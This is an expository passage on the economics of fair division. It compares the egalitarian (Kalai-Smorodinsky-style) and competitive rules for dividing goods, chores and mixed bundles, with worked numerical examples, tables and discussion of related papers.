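The theorems that support the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution are about sets of utilities. Despite its title, *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* defines a division problem as a subset of utility space. The economist John Roemer argued in 1986 that bargaining theory is a poor basis for distributive justice because describing problems only in utilities leaves out information about what people are dividing.

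Chen and Maskin (1999), in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, give an example with one unit of a single good. Person 1's utility rises quickly over the first quarter of the good and slowly afterwards:

u₁(x) = 2x up to x = ¼, and ⅔x + ⅓ beyond it.

Person 2's utility rises slowly at first and quickly over the last quarter:

u₂(x) = ⅔x up to x = ¾, and 2x − 1 beyond it.

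However they divide the good, their utilities add up to 1. The feasible set is therefore a symmetric triangle, and every solution that satisfies symmetry and Pareto optimality gives each person a utility of ½, which means giving person 1 a quarter of the good and person 2 three quarters. An equal split, which is probably the most common way for two people to divide anything, would give utilities of ⅔ and ⅓, so the axioms rule it out.

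The points form avoids this particular result by assuming that each part of the good is worth as much as any other, which is false for these two people. With only one item, everybody puts all 100 points on it, and the egalitarian division rule gives equal shares.

De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, objects that it is hard to tell what the axioms require when the description of the problem leaves out the goods. In one of his examples, two risk-neutral people can agree on payments of up to 4 dollars for either of them, and more for one means less for the other. Agreeing on 2 dollars each seems reasonable. In another, the first person can get up to 16 dollars and the second still only 4. If we divide the first person's dollars by four, the two feasible sets are identical, so the solution for the second case gives the first person an average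 of 8 dollars and the second person 2. Dividing four apples and four bananas between two people with suitable tastes also produces the same feasible set. De Clippel does not say that these answers are wrong, but he objects that symmetry sounds like a requirement to treat people in the same position equally, yet here it also applies to people whose positions have little in common.

Roemer's own example is more extreme. Either the first person gets a silver dollar or the second gets a Rolls-Royce, and they can agree on any lottery between the two. Both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions recommend an even chance of each. Roemer expected real people to agree on a much higher chance of the silver dollar. De Clippel replies that in the first person's place he would let the other have the car, because the pleasure of giving somebody a Rolls-Royce is worth more to him than a dollar. The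 model leaves out this pleasure because it assumes that people care only about what they themselves receive. De Clippel thinks Roemer's prediction is more plausible when the prizes are closer in value.

### Can the axioms refer to goods instead?

If the problem is that the axioms refer only to utilities, we could restate them for goods and check whether the theorems still hold. Roemer, in *Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory*, did this for Nash's axioms in a setting with lotteries over a fixed list of alternatives, and found that they hardly restrict the outcome. Nash's theorem had depended largely on the unstated assumption that only utilities matter. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon had already replied to Roemer's 1986 paper in *Equality of Resources and Equality* (1986), arguing that the reliance on utilities in these axioms is less extreme than Roemer suggests.

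Some theorems still hold. Chen and Maskin assume that two people use their shares to produce something, and require that better technology never hurt either of them. This requirement, Pareto efficiency, and equal utilities for people with identical utility functions together lead to the equal-gains solution. An equal split meets every requirement except efficiency, because drawing lots for the whole stock is sometimes better for both people than halving it.

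De Clippel did the same for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In his model, two people choose among outcomes that each give both of them a bundle of goods, possibly an empty one, and they can also agree on lotteries. If they disagree, they get nothing. The solution has to meet these conditions:

- It is efficient, and both people end up better off than with nothing.
- It does not depend on which of them we call person 1.
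- New outcomes hurt nobody, as long as they do not improve either person's best outcome.
- Preferences about bundles that are not on offer make no difference.

Two more conditions require the solution to pick every lottery that both people find just as good as the chosen one, and no others. Scale invariance is unnecessary because the axioms refer to preferences, not utility numbers.

De Clippel proves that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only one that meets all these conditions when there are two or more goods. With one good, other solutions meet them too, so the published version, *On the redundancy of the implicit welfarist axiom in bargaining theory* (de Clippel, 2015), states that the result holds if and only if there are multiple goods.

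His counterexample for one good uses the largest amount that each person could receive. Suppose the good is money and both people are risk-neutral. The possible outcomes are 30 dollars for person 1 alone, 10 dollars for person 2 alone, or 24 dollars for person 1 and 8 for person 2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution chooses the last outcome, which gives each person 80 per cent of their maximum. The rival solution starts from an even chance of the two people's best outcomes, which gives each person a relative gain of ½. It then raises the relative gains in the ratio of the largest amounts, here 3 to 1, until it reaches the edge of the feasible set. If one person's relative gain reaches 1 first, only the other's keeps rising. In this example, person 1 receives about 25.4 dollars on average and person 2 about 6.2.

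This rule meets every condition. New outcomes that leave the two maximums unchanged also leave the path unchanged, so both people can only move outwards along it. If the two people change places, the path switches accordingly. The rule uses only amounts of money that are on offer. There is no obvious reason to favour the person who could get more dollars, and a rule that favoured the other person would also meet every condition.

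The method fails with apples and bananas, because there is no longer a single "largest amount". The rival rule has to convert each person's best bundle into a common unit, such as the size of the basket with equal numbers of apples and bananas that the person would like just as much. That basket may not be available, and then its size should not affect the division. Counting the pieces of fruit in the best bundle also fails. Suppose we add a bundle that person 1 likes exactly as much as the old best one but that contains more fruit. Nobody's best outcome has improved, yet the path changes and someone ends up worse off, which the monotonicity condition forbids.

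The uniqueness proof also needs a second good. Its main step is to find one bundle that can replace both people's best outcomes, so that the problem becomes truly symmetric. Suppose that person 1's best bundle is three apples and three bananas, and person 2's is one of each. One apple and three bananas is about as good as the first bundle for someone who cares almost only about bananas, and about as good as the second for someone who cares almost only about apples. Giving person 1 the first of these tastes and person 2 the second doesn't change the solution, because tastes for bundles that are not on offer make no difference. With one good, no such bundle exists, because everyone prefers 30 dollars to 10 and no single amount can be as good as both.

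The argument therefore depends heavily on the condition about bundles that are not on offer, and de Clippel admits that this condition is more restrictive than it looks. For example, it rules out egalitarian equivalence with a reference bundle fixed in advance, such as the house in the divorce example. It does not rule out the egalitarian division rule, because that rule's reference bundle is a fraction of the stock, which a person could actually receive.

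The theorem still supports this rule only indirectly. It covers two people, and its proof uses problems that are not divisions of a common stock and preferences that are not additive. An arbitrator who only divides estates by points could accept the conditions for those divisions alone. In that case, the theorem does not show that only the egalitarian division rule satisfies them.

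## How does the rule divide goods, and how does it divide bads?

The main rival of the egalitarian division rule is the competitive rule. It divides goods by giving everyone the same budget of imaginary money, say 1 each, and finding prices at which everyone buys the best bundle they can afford and nothing is left over. Economists call the result a competitive equilibrium with equal incomes. According to Bogomolnaia and colleagues, Spliddit uses this rule.

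Under the competitive rule, nobody envies another person's share, because each person could have bought any other share with their own budget. Everybody also gets at least their fair share, the utility of an equal split. The budgets add up to n, so all the items together cost n, and one nth of everything costs 1, which is each person's budget.

With bads, the prices become wages. Everyone has to earn the same amount, each person picks the least unpleasant work that earns it, and the wages are set so that all the work gets done.

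For goods, the competitive rule turns out to be Nash's solution. Suppose a division makes the product of everyone's utilities, U₁ × … × Uₙ, as large as possible. Moving a little of item k from person i to person j raises Uⱼ by a proportion uⱼₖ/Uⱼ per unit moved, and lowers Uᵢ by a proportion uᵢₖ/Uᵢ. The product cannot rise, so only people with the highest ratio uᵢₖ/Uᵢ receive any of item k. Let that highest ratio be the item's price. Person i then spends

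uᵢ₁zᵢ₁/Uᵢ + … + uᵢₘzᵢₘ/Uᵢ = Uᵢ/Uᵢ = 1,

and gets Uᵢ units of utility per unit of money from everything they buy. No other item offers them more, so they have bought the best bundle they could afford. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed in 1959 that the converse holds too, which means that the competitive utilities are unique. The competitive rule for goods is therefore the Nash solution with "nothing" as the disagreement point.

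For bads, the link between competitive divisions and the product of disutilities is looser. Minimizing the product is no use, because it is zero whenever one person does no work. *Algorithms for Competitive Division of Chores* (2019) points out that maximizing it does not even give a Pareto optimal division. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that the competitive divisions are the critical points of the product among the Pareto optimal divisions, meaning the points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum or a minimum. At least one always exists, but there can be many.

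### The same numbers as goods and as bads

Suppose that person 1 values items a and b at 8 each, and person 2 values a at 2 and b at 4. If these are goods, person 1 should get a first, because person 2 cares relatively more about b. Under the competitive rule both items cost 1, and each person buys one. The egalitarian rule also gives person 1 a fraction s of b, chosen so that

(8 + 8s)/16 = 4(1 − s)/6.

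This gives s = 1/7, and each person's share is worth 4/7 of the whole.

Now let the numbers measure how unpleasant two jobs are. Person 2 should do a, and person 1 should do most of b. The competitive wages are 2/3 for a and 4/3 for b. Person 1 earns 1 by doing 3/4 of b, and person 2 earns 1 by doing a and the rest of b. Under the egalitarian rule, person 1 does 6/7 of b, and each person bears 3/7 of the unpleasantness they would bear if they did both jobs alone.

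| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 8 | 3 |
| Goods, competitive | 8 | 4 |
| Goods, egalitarian | 64/7 ≈ 9.1 | 24/7 ≈ 3.4 |
| Bads, competitive | 6 | 3 |
| Bads, egalitarian | 48/7 ≈ 6.9 | 18/7 ≈ 2.6 |

Higher numbers are better in the rows for goods and worse in the rows for bads. Under the competitive rule, person 1 gains nothing over an equal split of the goods, and person 2 gains nothing over an equal split of the bads. In each case, that person is indifferent between the two items at the going prices, so trading at those prices cannot help them.

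### Fair shares of goods

Both rules meet the fair-share guarantee, meaning that nobody ends up worse off than with an equal split. A stricter version requires that everybody end up better off whenever the equal split is not Pareto optimal. The competitive rule fails this stricter version in the example.

The egalitarian rule meets it. If all values are positive, everyone gets the same fraction t of the whole. If t were 1/n, everyone would be as well off as under an equal split, and since the egalitarian division is Pareto optimal, the equal split would be too. If some values are zero, leximin still cannot leave a few people at 1/n while others get more. Those few would value nothing that the others hold, since leximin would otherwise have given them some of it. They would then have everything they value to themselves, and by splitting it equally they would each get more than 1/n.

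The competitive and egalitarian rules can divide goods very differently. Suppose n people share n − 1 goods. Each of the first n − 1 people wants a different single good, and the last person likes all the goods equally. Under the competitive rule, every good costs n/(n − 1), so each single-minded person buys (n − 1)/n of their good and the flexible person buys 1/n of every good. With ten people, each single-minded person gets 90 per cent of the value they would get from having all the goods, and the flexible person gets 10 per cent. The egalitarian rule splits each good equally between the flexible person and the single-minded person who wants it, so everyone gets half of that value.

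Bogomolnaia and colleagues think the egalitarian rule is too generous to the flexible person here. If everybody starts with an equal split, the single-minded people can swap among themselves until each has (n − 1)/n of their good, without the flexible person's help, so they have little reason to settle for half. The egalitarian rule gives the same division as a market in which the flexible person has n − 1 times as much to spend as anybody else. The argument is strong for siblings who already own equal shares of an estate. It is weaker if nobody owns anything until the arbitrator decides, because then the flexible person can fairly object to getting a ninth of what the others get just for being easy to please.

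The egalitarian rule can also cause envy. Suppose three people have 100 points each for two goods. Person 1 puts all 100 on a, person 2 puts 60 on a and 40 on b, and person 3 puts 40 on a and 60 on b. The rule gives everyone about 44 points:

- Person 1 gets 44 per cent of a.
- Person 2 gets 56 per cent of a and 26 per cent of b.
- Person 3 gets 74 per cent of b.

Person 1 wants only a, but person 2 gets more of it. The competitive rule gives person 1 the larger part of a, and the three people end with about 56, 33 and 50 points. This envy doesn't arise with two people, because each person's share is worth at least half of everything to them, so the other person's share is worth at most half to them.

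### When there are more goods to share

If everyone has an equal claim to the stock, it seems reasonable to require resource monotonicity, which means that nobody becomes worse off when the stock improves. A rule without this property also gives somebody a reason to hide or destroy a newly found item.

The egalitarian rule fails the test with three people and these values:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
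| Person 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Suppose that at first there are only three goods, a, b and c. Each person gets their favourite, which is worth 3/5 of the whole to them. Then a fourth good, d, becomes available. Person 1 does not want it, so the obvious division leaves the other goods where they are and splits d between persons 2 and 3. The competitive rule does this, at prices of 1, 3/5, 3/5 and 4/5 for a, b, c and d.

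The egalitarian rule does not. Persons 2 and 3 would now each have goods worth 5 to them instead of 3, but the new good has also raised their ideal from 5 to 9. Their relative gain would fall from 3/5 to 5/9, while person 1's stayed at 3/5. To equalise the fractions, person 1 has to give each of them a fraction x of a, with

3(1 − 2x)/5 = (5 + x)/9.

The solution is x = 2/59. Person 1's relative gain falls from 3/5 to 33/59, or about 0.56, to compensate two people who have just become better off. Alice lost money in the joint venture for the same reason, when a new plan raised George's best possible gain.

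For goods with additive utilities, Nash's solution is resource monotonic and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is not. This is awkward because monotonicity is its main appeal, and Kalai and Smorodinsky criticised Nash's solution because a player could lose when the options improved. Their monotonicity axiom hardly ever applies when a good is added, because a new good raises the ideal payoff of everyone who values it.

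The proof for the competitive rule tracks the division as the stock gradually grows. If two people both receive some of item k, the ratio of value to utility, uᵢₖ/Uᵢ, equals the item's price for both. As long as the pattern of who receives what does not change, the utilities of people linked in this way stay in the same proportions. Together these people consume a growing stock of the same items, so all their utilities rise or stay level. The pattern changes only a finite number of times, and utilities do not jump when it does.

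The egalitarian rule is resource monotonic when only two people share. The competitive rule is resource monotonic in general, but only because utilities are additive. If people may need goods in fixed proportions, no Pareto optimal rule that guarantees fair shares is resource monotonic, even for two people and two goods.

### One egalitarian division of bads, many competitive ones

To divide bads, the egalitarian rule gives everyone the same fraction of the disutility they would suffer from doing everything, and makes this fraction as small as possible. If we take doing everything as a person's zero and doing nothing as their ideal, their relative gain is 1 minus this fraction, so the rule still equalizes relative gains and makes them as large as possible, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does.

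The rule is simpler for bads than for goods. If a division of bads makes the largest fraction as small as possible, then everyone's fraction is equal. Otherwise, everyone with the largest fraction could hand a little work to someone with a smaller one, which would lower the maximum. This argument can fail for goods, so the rule for goods needs leximin. For bads, a division with equal fractions always exists, the disutilities are unique, and they change only slightly if people's reports change slightly. A single linear program finds the division.

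The competitive rule, by contrast, can give several answers. Suppose two housemates share the cleaning and the cooking. Cleaning costs person 1 one unit of disutility and cooking costs two, and for person 2 it is the other way round. Three divisions are competitive:

| Wage for cleaning | Wage for cooking | Disutility of person 1 | Disutility of person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 2/3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
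| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

In the first division, cleaning pays so well that person 1 only has to do three quarters of it. Person 2 does the rest of the cleaning and all the cooking, and is no better off than under an equal split. In the last division, the roles are reversed.

The number of competitive divisions can grow exponentially with the number of people. Suppose that n people share n − 1 chores. Each of n − 1 specialists has a disutility of 1 for their own chore and 3 for every other chore. The last person is flexible, with a disutility of 1 for every chore. For any group of q ≥ 1 specialists, let their chores pay (q + 1)/q each and the other chores pay 1. The flexible person does 1/(q + 1) of each chore in the group, and each specialist does whatever remains of their own chore. Everybody earns 1, and nobody could earn it with less disutility, so the division is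 competitive. Each choice of group gives different disutilities, so there are at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 competitive divisions, which is 31 for six people and more than a million for 21. Across these divisions, the flexible person's disutility ranges from ½ to (n − 1)/n.

With two people, the number of competitive divisions is at most 2m − 1, where m is the number of bads. With two bads, it is at most 2n − 1, where n is the number of people. Both numbers are almost always odd, so one could take the division in the middle. For larger problems, Bogomolnaia and colleagues tentatively suggest the competitive division with the largest product of disutilities. This works poorly for the housemates. The products are 1.125, 1 and 1.125, which rules out the even-handed division and leaves the lopsided ones tied. If person 1's disutility from cooking rises from slightly below 2 to slightly above 2, the choice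 switches from the first division to the last, and person 1's total disutility doubles.

The egalitarian division of the specialists' chores is unique, but it gives the flexible person oddly little work, only 1/14 of each chore when there are six people. The specialists strongly dislike the chores they never do, and these dislikes count in their totals. If a specialist's dislike of each of the other chores were 100 instead of 3, the flexible person would do almost nothing. The 31 competitive divisions would not change, because they do not depend on exactly how much a person dislikes work that someone else does.

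### A rule without envy has to jump

Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that when at least four people share at least two bads, no rule that always gives a single answer can be Pareto optimal, free of envy and continuous in people's disutilities. Every way of choosing among the competitive divisions therefore sometimes jumps suddenly. They write "three or more agents" in the introduction to their paper on mixed bundles, but the theorem in both papers requires at least four.

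To see how the proof works, take two bads and four people with these disutilities:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Person 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Person 4 | 10 | 1 |

The Pareto optimal divisions without envy fall into three separate groups. In the first group, person 1 does all of a and between 10 and 17.5 per cent of b, and the others share the rest of b equally. The second group includes the division in which persons 1 and 2 each do half of a and persons 3 and 4 each do half of b. The third group mirrors the first, with person 4 doing all of b and a small part of a.

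Suppose a rule picks a division from the second or third group. We gradually change the tastes of persons 3 and 4 until person 3's disutilities for a and b are 1 and 2, and person 4's are 2 and 1. The first group stays the same throughout and never touches the others, but by the end it is the only one left, so the rule has to jump at some point. If the rule picks from the first group instead, we change the tastes of persons 1 and 2 in the same way, and only the third group remains.

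The egalitarian rule is continuous, so it must sometimes cause envy, as it does here. Doing everything would mean 11 units of disutility for person 1 and only 6 for person 2, so the rule assigns 11/17 of a to person 1 and 6/17 to person 2. Person 1 does nearly twice as much of a as person 2 because person 1 would hate the other job more. I doubt many housemates would accept that reason. Splitting every bad equally is continuous and causes no envy, but it is wasteful.

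The jumps matter more when people are less sure of their own preferences. Somebody who fills in a points form could easily write 19 one day and 21 the next. If this can double their workload, they will reasonably feel that the result is arbitrary, even if nobody envies anyone else's share.

### Less work can leave somebody worse off

For bads, the competitive rule also loses its advantage on resource monotonicity. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that, with two or more people and two or more bads, no Pareto optimal rule that gives a single answer can both be resource monotonic and guarantee fair shares.

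In their two-person example, cleaning gives person 1 a disutility of 1 and cooking a disutility of 4, and the reverse is true for person 2. If each does the chore they mind less, each has a disutility of 1, and this division is Pareto optimal. In any Pareto optimal division, at least one of them, say person 1, has a disutility of at most 1, because otherwise both would be better off under this one.

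Now a robot takes over eight ninths of the cleaning. An equal split of the remaining work would cost person 2

½ × (4/9 + 1) = 13/18.

To guarantee person 2 a fair share, the rule can give them at most 13/18 of the cooking. Person 1 has to do at least the other 5/18, which is a burden of 4 × 5/18 = 10/9. Person 1 bore at most 1 before the robot came, so they are worse off with it. If instead person 2 bore at most 1, the same argument works with a robot that cooks.

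Under the egalitarian rule, person 1's cost rises from 1 to about 1.7. This seems less unfair than the case of the good in the attic. Person 1's cost was low only because there was a lot of cleaning that person 2 hated, and once most of it is gone, person 2 can reasonably ask for help in the kitchen.

### Why bads are not goods in reverse

One might try to treat bads as goods by dividing exemptions from work instead of the work itself. Doing 30 per cent of a chore is the same as being exempt from 70 per cent of it, and people want exemptions.

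Bogomolnaia and colleagues explain why theorems about dividing goods do not apply to exemptions from chores. If n people share one unit of a chore, there are n − 1 units of exemption to hand out, but nobody can use more than one. When people divide ordinary goods, a person who is willing to pay can have the whole supply. A market for exemptions also limits how much of each exemption each person can use, and the theorems do not allow for such limits.

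With two people there is only one unit of exemption for each chore, so the limit never matters and the egalitarian rule divides exemptions from bads just as it divides goods. In the first example, person 1 receives all of a and 1/7 of b when they are goods, and is exempt from the same amounts when they are bads. Even with two people, the competitive rule treats goods and bads differently, because requiring people to earn equal amounts of money by working is not the same as having them spend equal amounts on exemptions.

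The limits also cannot explain the robot example, which has only two people. In that example, goods and chores differ because removing a chore both takes away exemptions and lowers everybody's starting burden, whereas removing a good only takes something away.

### How hard is it to find a competitive division of bads?

For goods, fast algorithms for the competitive rule have existed since the 2000s. When Bogomolnaia and colleagues compared the rules in 2017, they knew of no efficient algorithm for bads with more than two people. Since then, according to *Fisher Meets Lindahl* (2025), Simina Brânzei and Fedor Sandomirskiy have found a method that is exact and fast when either the number of people or the number of bads is fixed.

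If both numbers can grow, researchers have mostly settled for approximate answers. *Computing Competitive Equilibrium for Chores* (2024) describes a method whose running time grows roughly as n⁴m²/ε², where ε is the permitted error, but the method may have to store extremely long numbers. Newer methods take simpler steps, such as the gradual adjustment of wages studied in *Fully Distributed Tâtonnement for Chores Markets* (2026).

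In November 2026, two teams independently proved that finding an exact answer is as hard as any problem in a class called continuous local search, or CLS (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete*; Kroer, Mehta and Nan, 2026, *The Complexity of Computing a Competitive Equilibrium in Fisher Markets with Chores*). This explains why exact answers had been so hard to find. Small improving steps can lead to a solution of any problem in this class, but the number of steps may be enormous. Both proofs start from the problem of finding a critical point of a quadratic function on a box, which is already known to be this hard, and build a set of people and chores whose competitive wages give such a point. A fast exact algorithm would therefore solve every problem in the class quickly, and Liu and colleagues note that this would contradict several assumptions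 that cryptographers rely on.

The proofs use people who have to earn different amounts. Kroer and colleagues need only two amounts, 1 and a power of 2, but the competitive rule for equals requires everyone to earn the same amount, so its exact difficulty is still open. They also found a fast exact algorithm for an important special case, in which people differ only in how much they mind each of two qualities, such as a chore's length and dirtiness. The algorithm needs on the order of nm(n + m) arithmetic steps.

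A computer can quickly find the competitive divisions of ten chores among four housemates, but the housemates must still choose one. Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dividing Bads is Harder than Dividing Goods* that some competitive divisions are much fairer than others. A natural choice would be one that gives nobody a chore they hugely dislike, but Chaudhury and colleagues prove that even deciding whether such a division exists is strongly NP-hard, so a fast method for large problems is unlikely.

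### Rules between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky

The competitive and the egalitarian rule for goods belong to one family. Eckart, Psomas and Verma (2024), in *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores*, study rules that maximise the normalised p-mean

((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p),

where sᵢ is person i's relative gain and p is any number. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which gives the relative utilitarian solution. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which gives the competitive rule. As p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the smallest relative gain, which is what the egalitarian rule maximises.

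For goods, all the rules with p ≤ 0 are Pareto optimal and guarantee fair shares. A market helps to explain why. The first-order conditions for maximizing the p-mean describe a competitive division in which person i's budget is proportional to sᵢᵖ. If p is negative, the person with the smallest relative gain sᵢ has the largest budget. This budget is at least the average, so it can buy 1/n of everything, and even the worst-off person gets at least a fair share.

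If p is positive, the worst-off person has the smallest budget and the argument no longer holds. Suppose person 1 puts 60 points on a and 40 on b, and person 2 puts 70 and 30. The relative utilitarian solution gives a to person 2 and b to person 1, who gets only 40 of 100 points. Eckart and colleagues show that every positive p fails in some problem with two people and two goods, and that only p = 0 rules out envy.

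For bads, we minimise the mean of the relative disutilities, with p ≥ 1, and the guarantee becomes weaker. An equal split gives everyone 1/n, so the best mean is at most 1/n, and the sum of the sᵢᵖ is at most n × (1/n)ᵖ. Even if one person accounts for the whole sum, that person's relative disutility is at most n^(1/p) times the fair share of 1/n. With four people, this is twice the fair share at p = 2 and 1.15 times at p = 10. Eckart and colleagues prove that the bound is nearly exact for large p, and that no finite p guarantees fair shares. Fair shares are guaranteed only in the limit, where the rule minimises the largest relative disutility, as the egalitarian rule does.

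Dividing each person's disutility by their total is essential here. Eckart and colleagues consider rules that optimise a fixed function of people's raw disutilities, and prove that none of them can guarantee anything better than n times the fair share. That guarantee is worthless, because n times the fair share is a person's disutility from doing everything. For goods, the Nash solution avoids this problem because it is scale invariant.

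Some of the results also hold for indivisible items. A common standard for these allows envy only if removing a single item would eliminate it. For two people, the divisions are Pareto optimal and meet this standard for every p ≤ 0 with goods and every p ≥ 2 with chores. With three or more people, maximising the mean directly over whole items can fail even a weaker standard for goods at any p other than 0. Calculating the division as if the items were divisible and then rounding it works better, and for goods this leaves everyone at most one item short of a fair share.

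## How is the rule adapted when goods and bads come together?

An estate can include a debt-free flat and a house worth less than its mortgage, and a school can have courses that some teachers love and others dread. *Dividing goods and bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) studies how to divide such mixed bundles. It also mentions managers who add something pleasant to a list of tedious tasks to make the work more acceptable. Nobody can throw the unpleasant items away, so every item has to go to someone.

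Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mixed Fair Division* that getting nothing is a person's worst outcome when only goods are divided and their best when only chores are. When goods and chores are mixed, getting nothing usually falls somewhere in between, so it no longer marks either end of a person's scale from worst to best outcome.

### Why the whole bundle is no use as a yardstick

The egalitarian division rule compares people by the value of each person's share divided by the value they place on the whole bundle. If the bundle has two items and someone values one at 4 and the other at −4, the whole bundle is worth 0 to them, so this ratio is undefined.

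The comparison also breaks down when the bundle is worth having for one person and not for another. Suppose two housemates share a dog and the gardening, and can divide both by time:

| | Dog | Gardening | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 1 | −5 | −4 |

If both people must receive the same fraction of their utility from the whole bundle, U₁/2 must equal U₂/(−4), so one person can gain only if the other loses. The only Pareto optimal division that meets this condition gives person 1 all the gardening and 3/7 of the dog. Person 1 ends with a utility of −2/7 and person 2 with 4/7. Person 1 would gain from taking the whole bundle, but this division leaves them worse off than an equal split or receiving nothing.

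A different reference bundle would not solve the problem. Egalitarian equivalence requires everyone to be indifferent between their own share and some common bundle, and Bogomolnaia and colleagues give an example where no Pareto optimal division meets this requirement. Person 1 values items a and b at 1 and −2, and person 2 values them at −2 and 1. The only Pareto optimal division gives each person the item they like, so their utilities add up to 2. A common bundle containing amounts y_a and y_b of the items would be worth y_a − 2y_b to person 1 and −2y_a + y_b to person 2. These add up to −(y_a + y_b), which is never positive, so the two people cannot both be indifferent between the bundle and their own share.

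In their 2017 comparison of the two rules, Bogomolnaia and colleagues therefore concluded that the egalitarian rule is "no longer well defined" for mixed bundles and that the competitive rule is preferable by default. But their 2016 paper on mixed bundles had used a version of the egalitarian rule that produces a division in such cases.

### Measuring from an equal split

The 2016 version measures gains from an equal split instead of from nothing. Let Pᵢ be the total of person i's positive values and Nᵢ the total size of the negative ones. The whole bundle is worth Pᵢ − Nᵢ to person i, so the fair share is

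Fᵢ = (Pᵢ − Nᵢ)/n.

The best possible outcome for person i is to take every item they like and leave the rest to the others, which is worth Pᵢ. The rule picks the Pareto optimal division at which

(Uᵢ − Fᵢ)/(Pᵢ − Fᵢ)

is the same for everybody. The denominator is

Pᵢ − (Pᵢ − Nᵢ)/n = (1 − 1/n)Pᵢ + Nᵢ/n.

Likes and dislikes both add to this number, so they cannot cancel out as they do in the value of the whole bundle. The number is positive for anyone who cares about at least one item.

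If all the items are goods, Nᵢ = 0. Let sᵢ = Uᵢ/Pᵢ be the fraction of the whole bundle's value that person i receives. The relative gain becomes

(sᵢ − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n) = (n·sᵢ − 1)/(n − 1).

This rises with sᵢ in the same way for everyone, so equalising it gives the same division as equalising sᵢ, which is the rule for goods. If all the items are bads, Pᵢ = 0. Let rᵢ = −Uᵢ/Nᵢ be the fraction of the total burden that person i bears. The relative gain is then

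(−rᵢNᵢ + Nᵢ/n)/(Nᵢ/n) = 1 − n·rᵢ,

and equalising it gives the rule for bads.

A linear program can still find the highest common fraction t. It maximises t subject to Uᵢ ≥ Fᵢ + t(Pᵢ − Fᵢ) for every person. The shares of each item must now add up to exactly 1, because no gardening can be left unassigned.

For the housemates, the fair shares are 1 and −2, and the best outcomes are 4 and 1. Both denominators are 3, so the rule requires U₁ − 1 = U₂ + 2. Suppose person 1 keeps the dog and does a fraction x of the gardening. Then U₁ = 4 − 2x and U₂ = −5(1 − x), and

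3 − 2x = 5x − 3

x = 6/7.

Person 1 ends with 16/7 (about 2.29) and person 2 with −5/7 (about −0.71). Each gets 3/7 of their possible gain over an equal split.

The competitive rule gives a very different answer. For mixed bundles, goods have positive prices and bads have negative ones, so people are paid for taking bads. Here the dog costs 4, the gardening pays 2, and each person starts with 1 to spend. Person 1 does all the gardening, which brings their budget to 3, and buys three quarters of the dog. Person 2 buys the other quarter. Their utilities are 1 and ¼.

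Suppose now that person 1 also hates gardening, and values it at −5 instead of −2. The fair shares are −½ and −2, so the denominators are 4.5 and 3. Person 1 again keeps the dog, and the condition is

(4.5 − 5x)/4.5 = (5x − 3)/3,

which gives x = 18/25. The utilities are 2/5 and −7/5. Under the competitive rule, the dog costs 8 and the gardening pays 10, and each person has to earn 1 more than they spend. Person 1 keeps the dog and does 90 per cent of the gardening, and both people end with −½.

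| Person 1's value for gardening | Equal split | Egalitarian | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (1, −2) | (2.29, −0.71) | (1, 0.25) |
| −5 | (−0.5, −2) | (0.4, −1.4) | (−0.5, −0.5) |

In both cases the egalitarian rule leaves person 1 better off than with nothing and person 2 worse off. The competitive rule leaves either both people better off than with nothing or both worse off, but person 1 gains nothing over an equal split.

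### Which best outcome counts?

With an equal split as the disagreement point, the formula matches the Kalai-Rosenthal variant rather than the standard Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The standard ideal point ignores agreements that leave anybody below the disagreement point, but the formula includes them. It counts person 1's best outcome of 4, even though that outcome leaves person 2 with all the gardening and a utility of −5, below the −2 of an equal split.

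Some authors define the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in this broader way. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020), for example, defines each player's maximum as what they could obtain "if other players were disregarded".

Suppose we use the narrower ideal point for the original housemates. Person 1 can get at most 2.8 without pushing person 2 below −2, by keeping the dog and doing 60 per cent of the gardening. Person 2 can get at most 0.25 without pushing person 1 below 1. The largest acceptable gains are therefore 1.8 and 2.25, and the condition becomes

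(3 − 2x)/1.8 = (5x − 3)/2.25.

Now x = 0.9, and the utilities are 2.2 and −0.5. Person 2's share of the gardening falls from about 14 per cent to 10 per cent, although nobody's tastes have changed.

The case for the narrower ideal is strong if either person can insist on an equal split. Rachmilevitch describes an axiom, satisfied by most bargaining solutions, that outcomes leaving somebody below the disagreement point do not affect the solution, since people would never agree to them voluntarily. The 2016 formula violates this axiom. It also no longer guarantees each person at least half of their largest acceptable gain. When both housemates hate gardening, the acceptable Pareto optimal divisions form a straight line from (1, −2) to (−0.5, −0.5). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with the narrower ideal is the midpoint, (0.25, −1.25), and so is the Nash solution. The formula gives (0.4, −1.4),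 where person 2 gets only 40 per cent of their largest acceptable gain.

The broader ideal is more practical because we can calculate each person's scale from that person's own values. It also makes the formula match the rules for goods and for bads, which the narrower ideal does not do. In the divorce example with the house, car and boat, measuring from an equal split changed the division.

One has to choose between a rule that agrees with the existing division rules and a rule that follows bargaining theory. This choice doesn't arise for pure goods measured from receiving nothing, because one person can take everything without pushing the others below zero. With mixed bundles, an arbitrator who promises everyone "the same fraction of their best outcome" must also make this choice to specify the division.

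### Good news for everyone, or bad news for everyone

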